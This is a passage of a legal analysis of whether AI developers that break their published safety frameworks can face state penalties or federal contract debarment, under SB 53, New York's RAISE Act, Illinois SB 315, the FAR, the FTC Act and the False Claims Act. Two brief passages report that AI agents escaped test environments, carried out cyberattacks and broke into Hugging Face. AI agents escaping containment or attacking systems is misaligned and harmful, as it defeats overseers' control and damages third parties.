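SB 53's main duty, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models. The duty covers companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois later used the same revenue threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

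The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer applies as a result, and how it reviews those safeguards before deployment. The law requires the developer only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the developer. A developer could probably comply with cautious language that commits it to very little.

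Once a large developer has published its framework, however, the law requires the developer to follow it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said this would make companies "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks", with monetary penalties for those that don't meet them.

If a developer's SB 53 framework promises a biological weapons filter on every model above a threshold, the developer fails to comply when it releases such a model without the filter. The section does not require intent, so California would not have to prove that the executives knew the filter was missing.

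A developer may still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer might drop the filter requirement on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. It would argue that it complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. California could answer that the developer must comply with its published framework, which still required the filter on Tuesday. The text does not settle this, so the company's internal records of when it adopted the change could matter a great deal. In the test case there was no change, so this defense is unavailable.

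The law also makes it hard to omit a safeguard quietly. By the time it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to fulfill its framework. If the developer in the test case disclosed the missing filter, it would in effect admit that it had broken its framework. If it didn't mention the omission, the report might be incomplete or misleading. If it claimed that the filter was there, it would violate a separate ban on false claims.

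That ban covers materially false or misleading statements about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A related ban covers such statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Both exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An engineer's honest report that the filter was working, based on a test that later turned out to be faulty, would probably qualify. Executives who knew there was no filter could not use the exception. The exception also applies only to statements, so good faith is no defense to the separate charge of failing to follow the framework.

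California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty that depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. The section does not define a single violation, so the state might argue that one release involved several, such as the missing filter and a false report about it. Only the state attorney general, not a federal debarring official or a customer, can sue for the penalty.

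### Which document the law enforces

The duty to comply covers the developer's "frontier AI framework", which may not be its best-known safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework for purposes of the California law. That document overlaps only in some areas with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as the foundation of its approach to severe risks and says includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

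Anthropic likewise published a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that it was the first major AI company to release its plans for complying with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic says much of the framework came from practices it already followed under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

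Suppose a developer promises the biological weapons filter in its well-known policy but only "appropriate safeguards" in its SB 53 framework. If it released the model with weaker protection, it would break the policy but might comply with the framework. Releasing the model with no protection would probably break both.

The more natural reading of SB 53 is that OpenAI designates one document as its framework and has to follow that one, not its better-known Preparedness Framework. The statute requires a developer to write and publish "a" framework and penalizes failure to comply with "its own" framework. California could still try to enforce the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes its SB 53 framework as documenting its "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework also seems to fit that description, and a company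 should not be able to escape the law by retitling its documents.

SB 53's ban on false statements is broader, covering what a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk in general. A company that falsely claimed to be following its better-known policy could therefore violate the law even if that policy was not its legal framework.

In February 2026 a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disputed the accusation and told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The company did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May, so in February it was less clear which document SB 53 required it to follow.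 The watchdog's accusation was not an enforcement action and cannot produce the kind of court ruling that the FAR requires.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both acts include California's central duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as well as its ban on false statements, with the same exception for good faith.

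| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the framework begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for breach of the framework | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
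| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The Illinois penalties come from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the Senate's engrossed version, which includes the Senate's amendments.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* finds that the major developers "already voluntarily" adopted frameworks as an industry best practice, but that mandatory disclosures are necessary because not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A framework that promised only "appropriate safeguards" would be easier to challenge under the New York wording.

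New York lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules under the act and fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. Such a fine would not help a debarring official much, because the office imposes it after its own hearing, and the FAR's definition of a civil judgment generally requires a court.

The Illinois audit could make violations much easier to discover. Each year an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer must report whether the company has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. An auditor's report that the biological weapons filter was missing would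 not be a judgment, but it would give the attorney general a good reason to sue.

Illinois also requires large developers to let safety staff report violations anonymously inside the company and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses. If an engineer reported the missing filter in March, the executives would struggle to claim in July that they did not know about it. The test case assumes that they knew, but their knowledge may be the hardest fact to prove in a real dispute.

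All three laws could apply to the same release. According to Crowell & Moring, the new laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, which would include almost every major developer in the world. By 2028, a single missing filter could therefore lead to three lawsuits, and a debarring official might have to consider three different outcomes.

### If federal law overrides the states

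Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on AI safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but the federal government can ask a court to strike one down. If Congress preempted the duty to follow a framework, states could no longer enforce it against new releases, and the developer's framework in the test case would again be a voluntary promise.

The effect on older cases would depend on the federal statute. A statute that applied only to future conduct would leave an earlier California judgment in place, and an official could still rely on it. If an appeals court reversed the judgment, the developer would have a strong argument for ending any debarment based on it, because FAR 9.406-4 lists the reversal of a civil judgment as a reason an official may shorten or narrow a debarment.

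A federal law might also coexist with the state laws. The Illinois text lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, including on independent audits. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois act. New York has a similar arrangement, but only for reporting safety incidents. In either state, the attorney general could still obtain a judgment against a developer that broke the federal standard it had chosen.

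Replacing the state duties with a federal one would not automatically make debarment easier. An official would still need to use one of the existing causes unless Congress or the FAR Council also made violating the federal duty a cause for debarment.

### Whether a state penalty counts as an "offense"

The closest listed cause is FAR 9.406-2(a)(5), which covers a conviction or civil judgment for "any other offense indicating a lack of business integrity or business honesty". The offense must also seriously and directly affect the company's present responsibility.

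A California court order requiring a developer to pay a penalty under SB 53 is a civil judgment. It is less clear whether that judgment is for an "offense". The developer would argue that the word means a crime, and that SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. The reference to civil judgments would still have a purpose on that reading, because a company that steals from a customer may lose a civil suit even if no prosecutor charges it.

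But the FAR's drafters seem to have used "offense" more broadly. Where they meant a crime, they generally wrote "criminal offense", as in paragraph (a)(1) and the definitions of "conviction" and "indictment". The phrase "any other offense" also implies that the earlier items in paragraph (a) are offenses, and one of them is the violation of state antitrust statutes, which states can enforce through civil suits. And under FAR 9.406-1, officials considering any debarment, including one for breach of contract, should consider whether the contractor's principals "tolerated the offense".

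The developer has a better argument from the rest of the list. Fraud, bid-rigging, theft, bribery, forged records and false labels all involve cheating someone. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before it, and failing to install a safety filter is not very similar to those offenses. The official could reply that paragraph (a)(5) already sets the test for other offenses, which is whether they indicate a lack of business integrity or honesty. If the developer's conduct meets that test, it should not matter that the state law concerns safety.

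On the wording alone, a civil violation of SB 53 can probably count as an "offense". The dispute would then mostly be about what the violation shows about the company.

### Dishonesty or poor compliance

A judgment against a developer for breaking its framework does not necessarily show dishonesty. SB 53 does not require intent, so a developer that misconfigured its filter by accident could owe a penalty under the same provision as one that removed the filter deliberately. The first developer still has a compliance problem, but an official who treated the judgment against it as proof of dishonesty would go well beyond what the court decided.

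The official would therefore need to look at the court's findings. The attorney general has a reason to prove that the executives knew, since the penalty depends on severity and a knowing violation is presumably more severe. If the court found that they saw the test results, knew the filter was missing and approved the release anyway, the judgment would be far more useful for debarment than an order to pay $1 million with no such findings.

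The type of violation also matters, because the official must have a judgment "for" the relevant offense. The same penalty section covers failing to publish a required document, failing to report a safety incident, making a false statement and breaking the framework. If the attorney general sued over the missing filter but the final judgment was only for publishing a report two weeks late, paragraph (a)(5) would fit poorly, since a late report is usually weak evidence of a company's lack of integrity.

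Even if the executives are found to have known, the developer could argue that breaking a promise is different from lying. It may have intended to install the filter when it published the framework, then changed its mind when a competitor released a similar model. Similarly, a factory owner who deliberately exceeds a pollution limit breaks the law but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone.

This argument works better against "honesty" than against "integrity". If a company knowingly breaks a legal duty because it expects to earn more than the $1 million penalty, an agency has reason to doubt that it will keep other costly promises, such as a promise to limit its use of government data. The official's case is stronger still if the company hid the violation. If it announced on release day that the filter was missing and explained why, it would still have violated SB 53, but it would be hard to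 call dishonest.

A judgment for a false statement under SB 53 may avoid the dispute over "offense". Paragraph (a)(3) lists "making false statements", and it does not require the official to show that the offense seriously and directly affects present responsibility. But SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements and sincere but unreasonable ones, so a developer that lost a case over an honest but careless statement would have grounds to argue that it had not made a false statement in the FAR's sense.

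Under paragraph (a)(5), the official also has to connect the offense to the company's trustworthiness as a contractor. This is fairly simple if an agency was using the same unfiltered model, but harder if the developer removed the filter only from its public version. The New York and Illinois acts make the second situation more likely. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so lawsuits under the acts will tend to concern private users. The official would then have to rely on what the violation shows about the company's management, and the developer could object that this connection is too indirect, since the paragraph uses the word "directly."

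### Settlements without an admission

Most developers would probably rather settle an SB 53 case than lose it in public. The FAR's definition of a civil judgment includes settlements, but it covers only the disposition of a civil action by a court. If the developer paid the state before the attorney general filed suit, there would be no civil action and almost certainly no civil judgment.

If the attorney general sued and the court entered a judgment that the parties had agreed to, the definition would almost certainly apply. Even if the judgment included a sentence in which the company denied wrongdoing, the court would still have ordered it to pay a penalty for the violation described in the complaint.

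A private settlement after the lawsuit begins is the difficult case. Suppose the developer pays $800,000 but denies liability, and the attorney general drops the suit. The FAR lists verdicts, decisions, settlements and stipulations, followed by any "other disposition that creates a civil liability for the complained of wrongful acts". The developer would argue that it is liable only under the settlement agreement, not for the missing filter. It could add that the parties, not the court, disposed of the case.

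The official could point out that the definition does not mention an admission. By contrast, a criminal case that prosecutors resolve without the court's participation counts as a conviction only if the resolution includes an admission of guilt. The drafters evidently knew how to require an admission and did not do so for civil cases. It is therefore hard to argue that a denial of wrongdoing alone keeps a settlement outside the definition. It is less clear whether a dropped lawsuit is a disposition "by" a court that "creates a civil liability", and the exact terms of the settlement and dismissal would matter.

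A developer that settles a case might not have to disclose the settlement when it bids for a federal contract, but could still face debarment because of it. The government contracts blog SmallGovCon describes a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over the award of federal contracts. A court had found a contractor, Vanquish, at fault in 2019, but the parties later settled without an admission of fault and the court vacated its judgment. A competitor argued that Vanquish still should have disclosed the matter when it bid. GAO disagreed, because the disclosure rule covers findings that lead to the payment of a fine, penalty, damages or similar sum, and a payment under a no-fault settlement doesn't count. The debarment definition, however, expressly includes settlements.

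A settlement can also leave the official with very little evidence. The FAR provides an additional hearing with witnesses for disputes over important facts, but the company has no right to one when the proposed debarment rests on a civil judgment. That is reasonable after a trial, since a court has already heard the evidence. But a settlement may contain no findings about who knew that the filter was missing. The official could call it a civil judgment and still be unable to explain why it indicates a lack of integrity, unless the agency had obtained the company's records elsewhere.

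All of this gives a developer with large federal contracts a reason to settle early. A $1 million penalty might cost it less than a week of lost government sales. It might be willing to pay the full amount before the attorney general files suit, or to accept a judgment for a late report if the attorney general drops the claim about the filter. California does not have to consider federal agencies' interests when it negotiates these terms.

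### The separate rule for grants

A developer that also receives federal grants faces a second set of exclusion rules. Their definition of a civil judgment, in 2 C.F.R. § 180.915, uses nearly the same words as the FAR's, so it raises the same questions about settlements. But these rules have their own list of causes for debarment, in § 180.800, and an official who cannot fit the developer's conduct into the FAR's list would have reason to consult it.

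An exclusion under the grants rules also applies to contracts, because FAR 9.401 requires agencies to treat it as a debarment or suspension under the FAR. A developer with a research grant from one agency and a software contract with another could be barred from new contracts because of a case that began with the grant. A developer that sells only through ordinary procurement contracts, like the one in the test case, is less exposed to this risk.

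### The test case with a judgment and with an investigation

Suppose California sues the developer and wins. The court finds that the SB 53 framework required the filter, that the executives knew the model was above the threshold, and that they released it without the filter while publishing a report that implied the filter was there. It orders the company to pay $1 million for breaking the framework and another $1 million for the misleading report.

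The official would then have a plausible cause under paragraph (a)(5) and perhaps a second under (a)(3). The judgment would establish the main facts, and its findings about knowledge and concealment would help show a lack of integrity. The developer would probably contest whether the violation "directly" affects its responsibility as a contractor, especially if no agency had used the unfiltered model. It might also have replaced the executives and restored the filter during the lawsuit, which could easily take a year or more. The cause for debarment would still exist, but those changes would affect whether the official should exclude the company now.

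The official responsible for debarment might learn of the judgment from the developer's next bid. Contractors competing for larger contracts answer questions about their legal history. If the developer reports a civil judgment in its answers, the contracting officer must notify the official before awarding the contract.

Suppose the attorney general has opened an investigation but has not sued. Paragraph (a) is unavailable because there is no conviction or civil judgment. Even powerful evidence, such as a leaked email in which an executive approves the release "without the bio filter", would not change this. If the official did not want to wait for the state, the main alternative grounds for debarment would be a breach of contract or the catch-all.

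The official could also consider suspension, which needs only adequate evidence of a listed cause, such as making false statements. Under FAR 9.407-1, an indictment or an official state finding on factual or legal matters is adequate evidence. Opening an investigation is not a finding, and neither is a complaint the attorney general files in court, so the official would have to assess the underlying evidence, including its credibility and any corroboration. The leaked email, together with a published report claiming that the filter was in place, might well be enough. If the company denied a watchdog's accusation, the accusation would probably not be enough without supporting documents.

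## When the developer made false statements about its safety practices

Suppose that on the day of the release, the developer in the test case also publishes a safety report stating that the model has every safeguard its framework requires. The executives who approve the report know that the biological weapons filter is missing.

Debarment is considerably easier when a developer has made false statements about its safety practices, because the FAR lists fraud and false statements as causes, but not unsafe products. Which cause applies depends on who received the statements and whether a court has ruled on them.

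| Who received the false statement | If there is a conviction or civil judgment | If no court has ruled |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and the public | False statements, (a)(3) | Only the catch-all, (c) |
| Investors | False statements, (a)(3) | Only the catch-all, (c) |
| A contracting officer | Fraud connected with a public contract, (a)(1), or false statements, (a)(3) | Failure to disclose a False Claims Act violation, (b)(1)(vi), or a serious contract violation, (b)(1)(i) |

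A developer might publish a false statement in a safety report, repeat it to investors and include it in a proposal for a federal contract. The statement in the proposal would usually give the official the strongest case for debarment.

### Statements to the public

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

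A developer can break a promise without having deceived anyone, since it may have made the promise honestly and changed its mind later. The promise was deceptive from the start if the developer never meant to keep it. It could also become deceptive later, if the developer secretly dropped the filter but left the promise on its website, where customers would still take it as a description of the company's current practice.

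The safety report in the test case is simpler because it makes a false statement of fact, that the filter is there. The developer's earlier intentions do not matter.

Privacy policies are a good comparison because companies also write their own and few customers read them. For more than two decades, the FTC has brought deception cases against companies that broke their privacy policies. A safety framework seems no different in principle, although many framework commitments are vaguer than a promise not to sell someone's data. It would be hard to prove that a developer lied when it said it "aims to address" severe risks.

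The FTC generally presumes that express claims are material. The developer might try to rebut this presumption by arguing that people who use a chatbot to write emails do not choose it for its biological weapons filter, but some customers, such as universities with biology laboratories, may care a lot about the filter.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC is investigating AI developers, although no public report suggests that it is examining whether they broke their safety frameworks. It opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

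On October 14 the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, as it would need to do for a deception case.

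The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

As of November 4, the FTC had not announced any formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI or given a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). A debarring official could not use the inquiry as a cause at this stage.

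### Why an FTC order is not a listed cause

An FTC finding that the developer had deceived the public would not fit the "unfair trade practice" cause in FAR 9.406-2(b)(1)(iv), which covers only certain import, export-control and foreign-content violations. The definition in FAR 9.403 assigns the determination of each violation to the International Trade Commission, the Secretary of Commerce, or the head of the agency that received a false certificate, and gives the FTC no role.

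The closest of these violations is a knowingly false statement in a certification about a product's foreign content. That might conceivably cover a developer that certified its model as American after building it on a Chinese one, but it would not cover a developer that lied about a filter.

The official might instead try paragraph (a)(3), which covers "making false statements" but requires a conviction or civil judgment. If the FTC brings a case before its own administrative judge, the resulting order is not a civil judgment, because the FAR's definition requires a court to have disposed of a civil action. The only agency decision the definition includes is a final determination of liability under the Program Fraud Civil Remedies Act, which lets agencies pursue smaller false claims themselves. The drafters could have added FTC orders in the same way if they had wanted to include them.

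The FTC can also sue in federal court. If the developer agreed to a court judgment there, the official would probably have a civil judgment based on the same facts. Two developers could therefore tell the same lie and only one might face debarment under paragraph (a), because the FTC brought only one of the cases in court. If a developer later violated an FTC order, the FTC could also take it to court for civil penalties.

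An administrative order issued after a full hearing could still support a suspension, because it would contain official findings. A consent order, in which the company accepts conditions without admitting anything, might not.

### State consumer-protection lawsuits

State attorneys general can bring similar cases directly in court. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Oregon followed on November 17. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Oregon accused the company of willfully violating the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act by misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children, and asked for at least $2.035 billion. OpenAI said it was working with experts on more safeguards and wanted AI policies that apply to the whole industry.

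Oregon also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop "misrepresenting the safety and age-appropriateness" of its products, according to Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. The article adds that California's recent lawsuit addresses OpenAI's role in the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Oregon's case is about children's safety, not a safety framework, but a state could use the same kind of law against a developer that lied about a biological weapons filter. If the state won, the official would have a civil judgment but would still need to show that it was for making false statements. As with SB 53's ban on false statements, the judgment could be for a statement that was only misleading. Paragraph (a)(3) would fit much better if the company were found to have lied willfully.

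Paragraph (a)(3) does not require the false statement to be connected to a government contract. A developer with federal contracts could therefore give the official a cause for debarment by lying to consumers about a product that no agency had bought. The developer could still argue that this lie is weak evidence of how it treats the government, and the official would have to consider that argument before excluding the developer.

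### Statements to investors

If the developer sells shares, the same false statement may also be securities fraud. That would depend mainly on whether the missing filter was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important, and on whether the company knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The missing filter might be material because it exposes the company to lawsuits, state penalties and the loss of government customers, including through debarment.

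Both the government and private investors can sue, and the FAR's definition of a civil judgment covers a civil action no matter who brought it. A shareholder class action could therefore produce a cause for debarment. A court must approve a class action settlement, so a developer would find it harder to argue that the parties alone had disposed of the case.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, can sue in court or bring an administrative proceeding. An order from an administrative proceeding would probably not be a civil judgment, as with the FTC. FAR 9.101, which covers a different part of the contracting rules, gives SEC administrative proceedings as an example of a "non-judicial process".

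The official would also have to check what the investors had proved. A company can be liable for a false statement in the documents it files to sell new shares even if it did not know the statement was false. A judgment on that basis might show only that the legal department had relied on an outdated description of the filter. If the court found that the executives knew the filter was missing when they approved the statement, the judgment would be much better evidence of dishonesty.

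### Statements to the government

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government, or causes someone else to submit one. The company may owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of any money recovered.

The government first needs a claim, a request for payment such as an invoice. A safety report on the developer's website is not a claim. If the developer charges an agency $100,000 a month for access to its model, each monthly bill is a claim. If the developer sells through a reseller, the reseller submits the bill, but the developer may be liable if it caused the false claim by lying to the reseller.

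The number of false claims depends on when the developer lied. If the developer honestly described its filter when it won the contract in January and removed the filter in June, the bills before June were probably accurate. If it lied about the filter in its proposal, the government could argue that every bill was false because it would not have signed the contract had it known the truth.

The claim must also be false or fraudulent. It clearly is if the developer certifies with each invoice that it complies with its framework when it does not. An invoice that does not mention safety can also be false because of what it omits. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a clinic that had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, for counseling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a claim can be fraudulent if it makes specific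 representations about a product or service but omits violations of important requirements, making the representations misleading half-truths.

An invoice for "Model X with biosecurity safeguards" could mislead the agency in this way. An invoice for "10,000 user licenses, July" is less likely to, because it accurately describes what the agency received. If the contract never mentioned the filter and the developer never told the agency about it, the invoice would probably not be false, even though the developer broke its framework.

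The company must have acted "knowingly", which includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. In the test case, the executives know that the filter is missing, but the billing employee who sends the invoice may not. The developer would have difficulty using that employee's ignorance as a defense if its executives also knew what the company had promised the agency. If they did not know, the government might have to show that they had recklessly failed to find out.

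A sincere misreading of the requirement might again be a defense, but only if the company believed that reading when it submitted the claim. An interpretation its lawyers came up with after the investigation began would not help.

The last element, materiality, would probably be the hardest to prove in the test case. National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026) summarizes the *Escobar* standard as requiring noncompliance "so central to" the contract's purpose that the government would not have paid had it known. Noncompliance with a requirement is not automatically material just because the contract labels that requirement a condition of payment.

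The agency's own behavior is some of the best evidence of whether the filter was material to payment. If the agency learned that the filter was missing and kept paying in full, a court would probably doubt that it was material. The government's case would be stronger if the agency stopped using the model immediately. An agency that wanted to be able to bring a fraud case would therefore have to be careful about how it reacted.

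The buyer's reason for purchasing the model matters too. A laboratory that bought it for work on dangerous pathogens could argue convincingly that it would not have bought an unfiltered one. An agency that bought it to summarize meetings would have a weaker argument, particularly if the developer had kept the filter on the agency's version and removed it only from the public one.

### The Justice Department's cybersecurity settlements

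The closest existing model for such a case is the Justice Department's use of the False Claims Act against contractors that neglected cybersecurity. The department announced its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in 2021 and recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement*. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements since the initiative began, 11 of them in cases started by whistleblowers.

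In the cases below, the promise was usually a security requirement in the contract or in the rules the contract incorporated. Several involved NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' networks.

| Contractor and date | What it had to do and allegedly did not | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Military health benefits contractor, February 2025 | Scan its systems for vulnerabilities | $11.2 million |
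| Defense contractor and its acquirer, May 2025 | Protect defense information as procurement rules required | $8.4 million |
| Biotechnology company, July 2025 | Build devices that met published cybersecurity standards | $9.8 million |
| Navy contractor, June 2026 | Fully implement NIST SP 800-171 | $507,144 |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | Follow NIST SP 800-171 on one of its networks | $2,042,518 |
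| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | Implement security controls, keep security plans and check its cloud provider | $13 million |
| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | Keep compliance records and control access to protected information | $5 million |

National Law Review reports that the contractor in the June 2026 case gave itself a perfect score of 110 on its security self-assessment. The government's own assessment gave it -170, on a scale that goes down to -203.

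ILC resembles the test case more closely in what the company allegedly knew. According to Arnold & Porter, outside consultants had told the company that dozens of controls were missing, and its former director of security said he had raised concerns internally without result. He filed the lawsuit and received $2.35 million of the settlement. An engineer who warned a developer about a missing filter would have a similar incentive to sue.

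The government did not need to show that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the allegations against ILC did not identify a cyberattack or data breach. By the same reasoning, the government could sue the developer over the missing filter before anyone had used the model to make a weapon.

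However, two differences weaken the comparison with AI frameworks. Investigators can check a contractor against the detailed list of controls in a government standard, but a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards gives them no such list. Most of these requirements also protected the government's own information, which makes it easier to argue that the government cared about them when it paid, whereas a framework mainly protects the public.

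The biotechnology settlement partly answers the second objection because it concerned the security of the product itself. Mondaq describes it as the first False Claims Act settlement over a medical device maker's failure to build adequate cybersecurity into its software. The government alleged that the company had falsely certified compliance with published standards, and the whistleblower sued even though there had been no data breach. Falsely certifying that an AI model has a promised filter would be a similar misstatement about a product.

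These cases are also settlements, so they show what the department will allege and what companies will pay to avoid a trial, but they do not establish that a court would have found the violations material. National Law Review says it is unclear whether cybersecurity requirements are central enough to many contracts to meet the *Escobar* standard, and it would probably be harder to show that a company's own safety framework meets it.

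### Whether exclusion followed the settlements

The reports on these seven settlements describe payments and give no sign that an agency excluded any of the companies. This is only weak evidence about how officials regarded the companies, because the Justice Department normally settles its own civil claims and leaves agencies free to suspend or debar the contractor. GSA's public database, the System for Award Management, would list any exclusion, along with the agency responsible and the cause.

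An official might decide that a company had already fixed the problem, which would weaken the case for debarment. ILC's parent company, for example, said that it had resolved the issues before settling and that it did not admit liability (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*).

### Fraud and false statements after a court case

A False Claims Act judgment against the developer would most naturally fall under paragraph (a)(1), which covers fraud in connection with obtaining, attempting to obtain or performing a public contract. A lie in the proposal concerns obtaining the contract, and a lie in an invoice concerns performing it. The developer does not have to win the contract, because the paragraph also covers attempts. If it lied about its filter in a losing bid, it would have submitted no invoice, but a conviction for fraud in the bid could still be a cause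 for debarment.

A company can be liable under the False Claims Act for reckless disregard, without intending to deceive anyone, so the developer might object that liability under the Act is not always fraud. That objection would be reasonable if the executives had never checked whether the filter was working, but not if they knew there was no filter and told the agency there was one.

The same lie would count as a false statement under paragraph (a)(3). That paragraph would also cover a conviction for knowingly lying to a federal agency, which can be a crime even if the agency pays nothing. Suppose the developer gave an agency a free trial of its model and falsely said in writing that the filter was on. There might be no invoice and therefore no false claim, but prosecutors could still charge the company with making a false statement.

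Most cases would probably end in a settlement. Whether the settlement counts as a civil judgment could depend on who began the case. In the ILC case, a whistleblower had already filed a lawsuit, so the settlement resolved a civil action. The government appears to have begun the June 2026 case against the Navy contractor without a whistleblower. If the government settled such a case before filing suit, the settlement would probably not count.

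### Failing to disclose a false claim

Under paragraph (b)(1)(vi), an agency may debar a contractor without waiting for a court. The cause applies if one of the contractor's principals (roughly, an owner, director, officer or senior manager) knew of credible evidence that the company had violated the False Claims Act in connection with a government contract and failed to disclose it to the government in time.

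The violation here is the failure to disclose the false statement. Suppose the developer's general counsel learns that the company has been certifying a filter that nobody installed. She has the certification, the invoices and an engineer's message confirming this. If she decides to say nothing and wait for the contract to end, the official may have a cause for debarment even though nobody has sued.

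The official would have to prove the knowing failure to disclose by a preponderance of the evidence. The text refers to "credible evidence" of a False Claims Act violation, so the official should not have to prove the violation itself as fully as the government would in court. But the evidence has to point to a violation, so materiality is again a problem. The general counsel could say that she knew the certification was wrong but reasonably thought the agency would have paid anyway.

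That defense would be much weaker if the contract stated that compliance with the framework was material to payment, as the clause on DEI discrimination does for its own requirements. It would also be weaker if the agency had asked about the filter before signing. If the only evidence was a general statement on the developer's website, the general counsel would have a good argument that there was no false claim to disclose.

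The FAR does not define "timely" in this cause for debarment. A company presumably has some time to investigate an allegation, since one engineer's suspicion may be mistaken. Waiting six months after its own investigation had confirmed that the filter was missing would be hard to justify.

The duty lasts until three years after the final payment on the contract. If the agency made its last payment in December 2027, a principal who discovered the false certification in 2029 would still have to disclose it. Replacing the executives who told the lie would not end the duty, because their successors would also be principals and might find the same records.

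This cause fits less well if the developer sells only through a reseller. The time limit refers to a government contract "awarded to the contractor", and the developer may have only a subcontract. The FAR's general definition of a contractor includes subcontractors, so the official could argue that the developer's principals had the same duty. The developer could answer that the reseller holds the only government contract involved. If the reseller's managers kept quiet even though they knew the developer had lied about the filter, the cause would clearly apply to the reseller.

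## The catch-all for other serious or compelling causes

An official who cannot show a serious contract violation, a court judgment or an undisclosed false claim can rely only on the catch-all in paragraph (c) of the FAR's list of causes for debarment. It covers any other cause serious or compelling enough to affect the contractor's present responsibility. It is the only cause that on its face needs no contract term, statute or court ruling, so it might cover a developer that broke its framework and did nothing else wrong. No court appears to have approved that use.

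### What the official has to show

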